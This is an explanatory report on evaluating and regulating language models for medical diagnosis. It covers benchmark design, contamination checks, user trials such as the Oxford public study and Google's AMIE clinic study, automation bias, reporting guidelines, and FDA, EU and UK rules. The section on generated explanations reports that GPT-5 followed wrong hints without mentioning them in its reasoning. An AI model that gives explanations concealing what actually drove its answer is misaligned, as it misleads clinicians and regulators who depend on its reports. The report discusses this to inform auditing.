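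Experts are thought to reuse a mental template for similar cases. If models did the same, a model's graphs for two lung cases would be more alike than its graphs for a lung case and a kidney case. The average similarity was 0.475 for cases in the same clinical group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. Patel also compared different models' graphs for the same case. Their similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong.

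The similarity score barely reflects medical content, so these results do not show that models reason alike whether they are right or wrong. About 89% of the score comes from the general form of the graphs, such as how often findings support diagnoses. Another 11% comes from counting two graphs as identical on features that both lack. Shared findings and diagnoses contribute about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels had a similarity of 0.466, almost the same as real graphs.

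When Patel measured content alone, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones, but both values were close to zero (0.0021 and 0.0006). Extracting the same explanation twice gave a content similarity of only 0.43, so the method misses much of the overlap. Patel therefore claims only that the graphs contain no detectable templates, and notes the lack of a clinician comparison group. Difficult cases from the same organ system can also call for different reasoning. The extraction seems sound, since Patel checked 30 graphs and judged 98.4% of their links correct. It could help an auditor find explanations that contain no comparison between diagnoses.

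### Test cases that the model has already seen

A model may have read a published case, along with its answer, during training. Rao and colleagues used public cases and couldn't rule this out. The journal conferences carry the same risk, so Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

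The percentages imply there were only about 34 later cases, so the model's true accuracy on unseen cases could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. The comparison suggests that memorisation didn't greatly inflate the model's accuracy, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they trained one model on the published answers and gave another the same answers in its prompt. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern. A hospital can use the same safeguard and keep some of its own cases private, provided that the developer does not retain them after the first test.

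The case description can also give away the answer. Buckley and colleagues gave Dr. CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases, and it named the correct broad category of disease in 69% of cases. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, it did so in only 38%. For 46 of the 72 patients, the answer counted as correct was the specialists' leading hypothesis rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

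### Disagreement among physicians

Physicians agree more on some judgements than on others. Brodeur and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for R-IDEA scores, 0.66 for the quality of differential diagnoses on the journal cases, and only 0.28 for the choice of the next test. The two graders gave the same score to 86% of the test plans, but they gave nearly all the plans the top mark. If each grader independently gave the top mark to nine plans in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. The uneven marks therefore partly explain the low kappa, and an auditor should report both kappa and the percentage agreement.

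Wu and colleagues used a more formal procedure. The three physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Requiring unanimity for severe harm keeps one unusually cautious physician from inflating the count. Under this rule, an omission that two physicians consider severe and the third considers moderate counts as moderate.

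### Developers' own scores and rare severe errors

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, trains models with feedback from many physicians, and publishes its models' scores on the benchmark. The scores may be accurate, but the company decides which behaviours earn points and can improve its models on those behaviours. An independent team with private cases is better placed to find a weakness that the developer didn't think to test for.

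Developers also choose how to present their results. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but did not give the share itself. The fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%, and a hospital would respond very differently to each.

An average score can hide rare but serious failures even when the grading is independent and correct. For example, a model that scores 60% on every conversation has the same average as one that scores 63% on 95 conversations out of 100 and 3% on the other five, but the second model gives one user in 20 an almost worthless answer. NOHARM reduces this problem by giving a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one and by reporting the rate of severe errors separately.

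Even so, the 1,100 tasks are versions of only 100 cases. By the rule of three, a system with no severe errors in 100 independent cases could still make them in about 3% of such cases.

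## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models?

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers when researchers give it a complete case. In practice, a patient or clinician chooses what to tell the model and decides whether to believe the answer. A good model may not help if the user leaves out important details or rejects a correct answer, so a hospital can't predict the effect of using a model from its score alone.

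In a randomised trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite two other studies with similar results. In the o1-preview study described earlier, physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In a study of chest X-rays, AI assistance did not make radiologists more accurate, and the AI again did better alone.

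These comparisons probably make the AI look better than it would in a clinic. A written case or an image already contains the information the model needs, whereas in a clinic the physician examines the patient and may know things that nobody has typed in. Even so, the physicians evidently did not benefit from many of the model's correct answers.

### Members of the public using chatbots

In 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 lay adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web), or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the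 relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

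Information was lost in both directions between participants and GPT-4o. The model named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when it had the whole scenario, which suggests that participants left out important facts. It named one in about 394 of 600 conversations, but fewer than 207 of the participants' final answers included one. The scoring may account for part of this gap, because one relevant condition was enough to count as correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right.

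The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

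Neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their accuracy on a scenario was unrelated to that of real participants. This is a reason for caution about the MedConf results, which also came from simulated patients.

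Pulse reports a study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, for example by telling patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. That may be true, but the Oxford trial is evidence that real users can make the results worse.

### Google's chatbot and 98 primary care patients

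The Oxford participants had to work out for themselves what to tell the model, whereas Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient. It chooses questions based on its current list of possible diagnoses, summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it, and then presents possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) described a clinical study of AMIE in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

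Patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Of the 114 who started, 100 completed the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), put it in the top three in 73 (75%), and listed it at any rank in 88 (90%).

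AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to grade it. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of the treating doctor. The researchers had sent that doctor AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit. If the list influenced the doctor's judgement, it could have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. That accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, but still high, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the result.

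A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for reasons including potential clinical harm, but none had to. The preprint reports that physicians spoke up in three cases, to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher count. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE hallucinated in one chat. It also reports that a doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

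There were no safety stops in 100 chats, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as about 3%. The study also excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint, so it provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needs an ambulance.

The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether patients would have done better or worse without AMIE. Evaluators compared AMIE's list of diagnoses with the treating doctor's without being told which was which. They judged the lists equally good in 67 cases, the doctor's better in 18 and AMIE's better in 13. They also rated the doctors' management plans as more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors had the patients' records and could examine the patients. In many cases they had also read AMIE's summary, so the comparison was partly between AMIE and doctors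 who had used it.

Doctors who completed a survey after reading the summary found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Only a trial with a control group could show whether those changes were good for patients.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used language models in routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the history of Penda's tool, AI Consult. Penda first added decision trees to its electronic records, but these covered only some common conditions. An early language model assistant brought some improvements in care. Penda then needed a version that would intervene at key decisions without sending so many alerts that clinicians would ignore them.

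*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, July 2026) reports on a new study of whether a tool that checks clinicians' notes benefited Penda's patients. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) describes what is probably the same trial. Pkhakadze reports that the tool showed no benefit over standard care and concludes that a capable AI doesn't necessarily produce a clinical benefit.

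A tool can catch real errors and still have little effect on patients' health. Suppose clinicians' errors would harm 5% of patients without the tool. If the tool flags 60% of these errors, clinicians act on half of the flags, and half of those corrections prevent harm, the share of patients harmed falls to 4.25%. A trial would need about 12,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A result of "no benefit" could mean that the tool misses errors, that clinicians ignore it, or that the trial was too small. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor needs the confidence interval and the figures for each step.

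### When users accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An average result can hide it completely. Suppose a physician and a model both diagnose 100 patients before the physician sees the model's answers.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 60 | 10 |
| Physician wrong | 20 | 10 |

The physician is right in 70 cases and the model in 80, including 20 where only the model is right and 10 where only the physician is. Suppose the physician sees the model's answers and adopts 10 of the 20 right ones, but also 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The physician ends with 72 correct diagnoses. A more sceptical physician who adopts 2 of the 20 right answers and none of the 10 wrong ones also ends with 72. Although their totals are the same, the first physician needs to check the model's answers more carefully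 and the second needs to take them more seriously.

An audit of reliance should report how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The auditor uses written cases to avoid any risk to patients. For each case, the auditor records the physician's diagnosis, shows the model's answer and records the physician's final diagnosis. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 cases contain only about five wrong answers, so the auditor has to add more. These should be errors the model has made, because an absurd answer is too easy to reject.

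The Oxford trial suggests that lay users are only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant conditions from a model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant.

It may also matter whether the physician or the model gives an opinion first. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that present the AI's answer first from systems that wait for the physician's initial judgement. Waiting protects the physician's independent opinion, but the software shouldn't pass that opinion to the model, because the model may adopt it, as in the experiment with wrong hints. An auditor should test the model using the same order as the clinical product.

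### Does displaying confidence help?

Displaying a confidence score can help users reject wrong answers only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores. AMIE recorded a probability for each diagnosis throughout the conversation, but its confidence rose whether its leading diagnosis was right or wrong. Its uncertainty did not differ significantly between the 55 successful conversations and the rest. A doctor who relied on these probabilities would also have become more confident in the wrong diagnoses.

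Brodeur and colleagues infer that showing physicians a model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Their data don't test this, because the treating doctors didn't see the reasoning, which was left out largely for being too long to read before a visit. Xu and colleagues cite a more direct study by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which physicians used a system that explained its treatment recommendations for sepsis. The explanations did little to increase physicians' reliance on the system, though that is a failure only if the recommendations deserved more reliance.

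Some models' confidence scores could be useful. In the study of blistering mouth diseases, a clinician who rechecked only Claude Opus 4.7's low-confidence answers could have found most of its mistakes. To find out whether clinicians would do this, an auditor can randomly show the score to some users and hide it from others.

The auditor again needs separate results for right and wrong answers, because a score can make users more sceptical of both. Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and users who can't see the score accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If showing the score lowers these figures to 70% and 40%, users accept 4 fewer wrong answers but also 16 fewer right ones. A third group could see scores shuffled between cases, to check whether users respond to the information in the score or only to the presence of a number.

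Users can also pick up confidence from a model's tone. One Oxford participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### How 37 physicians judged the models' reasoning

Physicians' trust also depends on how capable they think a model is. Xu and colleagues collected analyses of nine cases from language models and physicians. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Thirty-seven physicians with different levels of experience scored the analyses on several dimensions and ranked them. From these, the team calculated how capable each model seemed and compared this with its results on medical benchmarks.

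Physicians rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but their ratings rose more slowly as the scores increased. Benchmarks may reward knowledge that adds little to a useful case analysis, or physicians may struggle to tell a good model from a very good one. The second possibility would be a safety problem, because a model that is right 80% of the time makes twice as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time, and physicians might trust the two almost equally.

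Nine cases is a small sample, and the ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also measure opinions rather than behavior, and a physician who ranks a model highly might still check its answers carefully. An auditor could have the same physicians rate a model and then diagnose cases with its help, to see whether those who rate it highest also accept the most wrong answers.

### Rare harms and later versions

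Trials with users are usually too small to detect rare harms. If ChatGPT's answers seriously harmed one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who ask it health questions each week, 30,000 people would be harmed every week. By the rule of three, researchers could rule out a rate that high only if they followed up about 30,000 users and found no serious harm in any of them. The AMIE study had 98 patients, so monitoring after release is more likely to detect harms this rare.

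Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. They describe their findings as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users. In the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations to reduce delays, so the overall accuracy combines results from two models.

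Some findings should still hold when a model is updated. People will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, but a newer model may be better at asking about them. A hospital or developer could run a small user trial after each major update to check whether the results have changed. Suppose the old version names a relevant condition in 70% of conversations. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350 conversations with each version. Recruiting a different person for each of those 700 conversations would cost about £1,600 in fees, at the £2.25 the Oxford team paid each participant.

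## What do reporting standards and regulators require?

Reporting standards set out what researchers should disclose about a study, and regulations determine whether a company may market a product for medical use. A study can follow every reporting standard and still describe a dangerous model. A company may be able to offer a model to patients without publishing any study of it.

### Five reporting guidelines

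The TRIPOD-LLM guideline fits most of the studies described so far. It extends an older guideline for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025) presents a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. The other four guidelines cover narrower kinds of research.

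| Guideline | Studies it covers | Items that matter most here |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of language models in health care | Model version, prompts, settings, consistency of outputs |
| CHART (2025) | Tests of chatbots that give health advice | Model version, prompts, when and how researchers queried the chatbot |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy of an AI diagnostic test against a reference diagnosis | Source of the cases, accuracy with confidence intervals |
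| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support in real care | How clinicians used the system, its errors, changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | Software version, how users and the AI interact, analysis of errors |

None of the five reliably exposes a missing calibration result. TRIPOD-LLM comes closest, because the guideline it extends lists calibration as a performance measure. But researchers who study generated text can choose their own measures, so a paper that reports only accuracy could arguably comply. The confidence intervals in a STARD-AI report, such as 75% to 85% around an accuracy of 80%, show how precisely the researchers measured the model's average accuracy, but not how sure the model was about any one patient.

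Before these guidelines appeared, researchers often left out basic details. Huo, Boyle and colleagues reviewed 137 studies in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). In 136 of them, researchers tested a closed model without giving enough information to identify its version, and only 39% gave the date of their queries. Bedi, Liu and colleagues reviewed 519 studies in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that 95.4% measured accuracy but only 1.2% measured calibration or uncertainty. These reviews provide a baseline but don't show how well researchers follow the newer guidelines.

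Researchers cannot complete some reporting items for a proprietary product. For example, a researcher who tests a consumer app can often report only that its temperature setting and hidden instructions are unknown.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding. Software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

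1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

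The same language model can therefore be a device in one product but not in another. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but FDA treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which makes software that analyses them a device. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm is also a device. FDA reasons that in urgent situations, a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases.

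One of FDA's examples closely resembles a diagnostic language model. The software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a professional a differential diagnosis. It may name a single disease "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if it meets the other criteria.

This exemption depends on a probability that many models don't state. Suppose a model names a single disease in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. The patient had something else in one case in ten, which few physicians would call highly improbable. A developer could use calibration results to show that its model names a single disease only when the alternatives are unlikely, but the example sets no numerical threshold and doesn't call for such results.

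The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy had objected that the earlier version departed unacceptably from the Cures Act. The new version is more lenient about single recommendations but keeps the restriction on urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth.

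### Does a generated explanation allow independent review?

A language model can write a reason for any diagnosis, so a developer might argue that its product automatically meets the fourth criterion. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), an industry commentary, gives this argument some support. It concludes that FDA judges generative AI as it judges other software, by whether a clinician can independently assess the basis for its output. A physician can do this without knowing the model's weights. If a model recommends a drug because a guideline advises it for patients with certain findings, the physician can look up the guideline and check the findings.

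The opposing argument is that the "basis" for a recommendation means whatever produced it. A model's explanation can leave this out, as when GPT-5 followed wrong hints without mentioning them. A physician who reviewed such an explanation would see a plausible argument for the diagnosis, but not what led the model to it.

Two of FDA's examples suggest that an explanation alone isn't enough. In one, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and professionals have enough time to consider them. FDA still classifies the software as a device, partly because users can't find out which variables most influenced a recommendation or whether the developer tested the software on independent data. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. FDA classifies it as a device because users can't read the full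 studies or see which ones best match the patient.

FDA also recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, even if the software is proprietary. A model can't supply this information by explaining its answer to one case. A product that answers from its weights alone, with no published validation, is therefore unlikely to meet the criterion as FDA interprets it. The case is much stronger for a product that retrieves a guideline, shows how the patient's findings match it and lists missing information.

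FDA's recommendations don't include a test of faithfulness, so it is unclear how the agency would treat an explanation that is medically sound but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by deleting the findings its model cites from the input and showing that the recommendation changes.

### FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. It is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no new duties. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a formal policy could take several months or years. FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

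The paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The consultancy Innolitics gives the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the second answer less directive. Software for patients may also count as riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

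The FDA would then assess a product somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, giving it standard tests before observing it in more realistic settings. The tests cover ten areas, and several match the audits described earlier. One is calibration, where false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another is reliability, tested through repeated runs, paraphrased questions and reordered information.

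After the standard tests, a manufacturer might try the product on old patient records, or run it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from clinicians. Riskier products might need tests with trained actors playing patients, expert review of real cases or a prospective study. FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model alone. Experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of the product's manufacturer and the model's developer, and Innolitics reports that the same would apply to a language model used as a grader.

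A company that builds a medical product on another company's model may know little about that model. FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential files on matters such as training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A manufacturer could refer to a file if the developer gave permission. FDA would see the contents, but hospitals and independent auditors wouldn't. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, so few may submit files.

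*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. FDA's legal authority is uncertain. The agency says the paper doesn't address whether it would need new powers, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question its authority over devices that can perform the duties of doctors, who are licensed by the states in the US.

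### General-purpose chatbots

The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients to be a device, because the exclusion from the device definition covers only software for professionals. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview. Intended use largely explains the difference. OpenAI says its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company that advertised the same chatbot as a way to diagnose chest pain would find it much harder to argue that the product wasn't a device.

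Intended use is a poor guide to risk when people use a product for something else. A disclaimer doesn't make a wrong answer about chest pain less dangerous. But if every program that could answer a medical question counted as a device, search engines would too. Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, so it doesn't settle whether chatbots do.

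The European Union and the United Kingdom also rely on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model adapted for a medical purpose probably is a medical device.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

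Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is a class IIa device, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can review. It requires software to perform repeatably, which could be difficult for a model that gives different diagnoses for the same case. Manufacturers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of the devices' accuracy.

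The EU's AI Act adds further duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, which would include most diagnostic language models sold for that purpose. Their providers must:

- declare the system's accuracy and the measures used, and give users the information they need to interpret its output
- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and remain aware of automation bias
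- monitor its performance after release, and obtain a new assessment after a substantial modification.

These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date as 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and relying mainly on device law. Manufacturers need to check the current text of both laws before planning around these dates.

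The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, and the developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model as a whole, so a developer can comply without measuring how well its chatbot diagnoses disease.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices, including collecting data on safety and performance. The regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it and companies test how to assess new AI products. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

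The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further on outside scrutiny, but its advice isn't binding. Its guidance on large multimodal models, which accept inputs such as text and images, first appeared in January 2024. WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care. It also recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties after large-scale release, with published results broken down by groups such as age, race and disability.

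### Has any authority authorised a language model for diagnosis?

FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that none of them used generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc with a narrow language model function that clinicians supervise. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently. Neither describes an authorisation for diagnosis. UpDoc's product is used to follow up with patients between visits, and Innolitics says its conversations are based on a fixed protocol.

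FDA's "breakthrough" designation gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review, but the company still needs authorisation to market its product. Some companies have announced the designation publicly, as in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a November press release about software that drafts radiology reports. FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients while exempt from the usual authorisation. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

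Europe has certified at least one medical assistant that uses a language model. Germany's Prof. Valmed, which answers clinicians' questions from vetted medical documents, was certified as a class IIb device in 2025. It supports professionals who make diagnoses, which is very different from allowing a general chatbot to diagnose patients by itself.

### Calibration, audit access and monitoring

None of the American, European or British rules specifically requires a diagnostic language model to give calibrated probabilities. A manufacturer must show that its device is safe and performs as claimed, so it would need evidence for the number if the device displayed a 90% probability of pneumonia. It wouldn't need that evidence if the device displayed only "pneumonia", which gives developers a reason to leave probabilities out.

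Independent researchers have no general right to more access to a proprietary medical model than its developer sells. Under the AI Act, however, authorities can demand documentation and data for high-risk systems, and in some circumstances source code. The European Commission can also request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers could give selected experts the internal access that some researchers consider necessary for a rigorous audit, but a hospital can't use these powers.

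Monitoring duties are stronger, but they apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover a chatbot that isn't one. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and need a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance. These rules work best when the manufacturer controls the changes. If a hospital product runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without telling the manufacturer. The discussion paper treats how manufacturers should detect such updates as an open question, and lists contracts and technical controls among the options.

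### Should the rules be stricter?

Supporters of stricter rules argue that developers are best placed to find and fix a model's faults. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. These groups have an interest in limiting their own liability, but the argument is sound where only the developer can inspect the weights and knows when the model has changed. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they don't always do so.

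Opponents of heavier requirements before release point to cost and delay. Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests only one model version in one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The firm sells regulatory services and has campaigned for lighter premarket requirements since 2024, but it is right about the limits of a single study, as the Oxford trial of older chatbots shows. Strict rules for medical products could also push patients towards general chatbots that the rules don't cover. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on devices, told MedTech Dive that many companies already avoid regulated uses because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

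FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could work for frequent, minor errors, but it is much weaker for rare, serious ones. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers a week, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians review a random 1% of them. The reviewers would read 100 answers a week and see a dangerous one about every ten weeks, during which the product would give about 100 dangerous answers. For high-risk uses, monitoring should therefore supplement premarket testing rather than replace it.

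Some stricter rules would place little burden on developers. A regulator could require them to identify the exact model version in every medical product, announce changes in advance, and keep the old version available long enough for hospitals to repeat their tests. These rules wouldn't force developers to reveal trade secrets or delay a product's first release, and hospitals would know when their earlier test results no longer applied.
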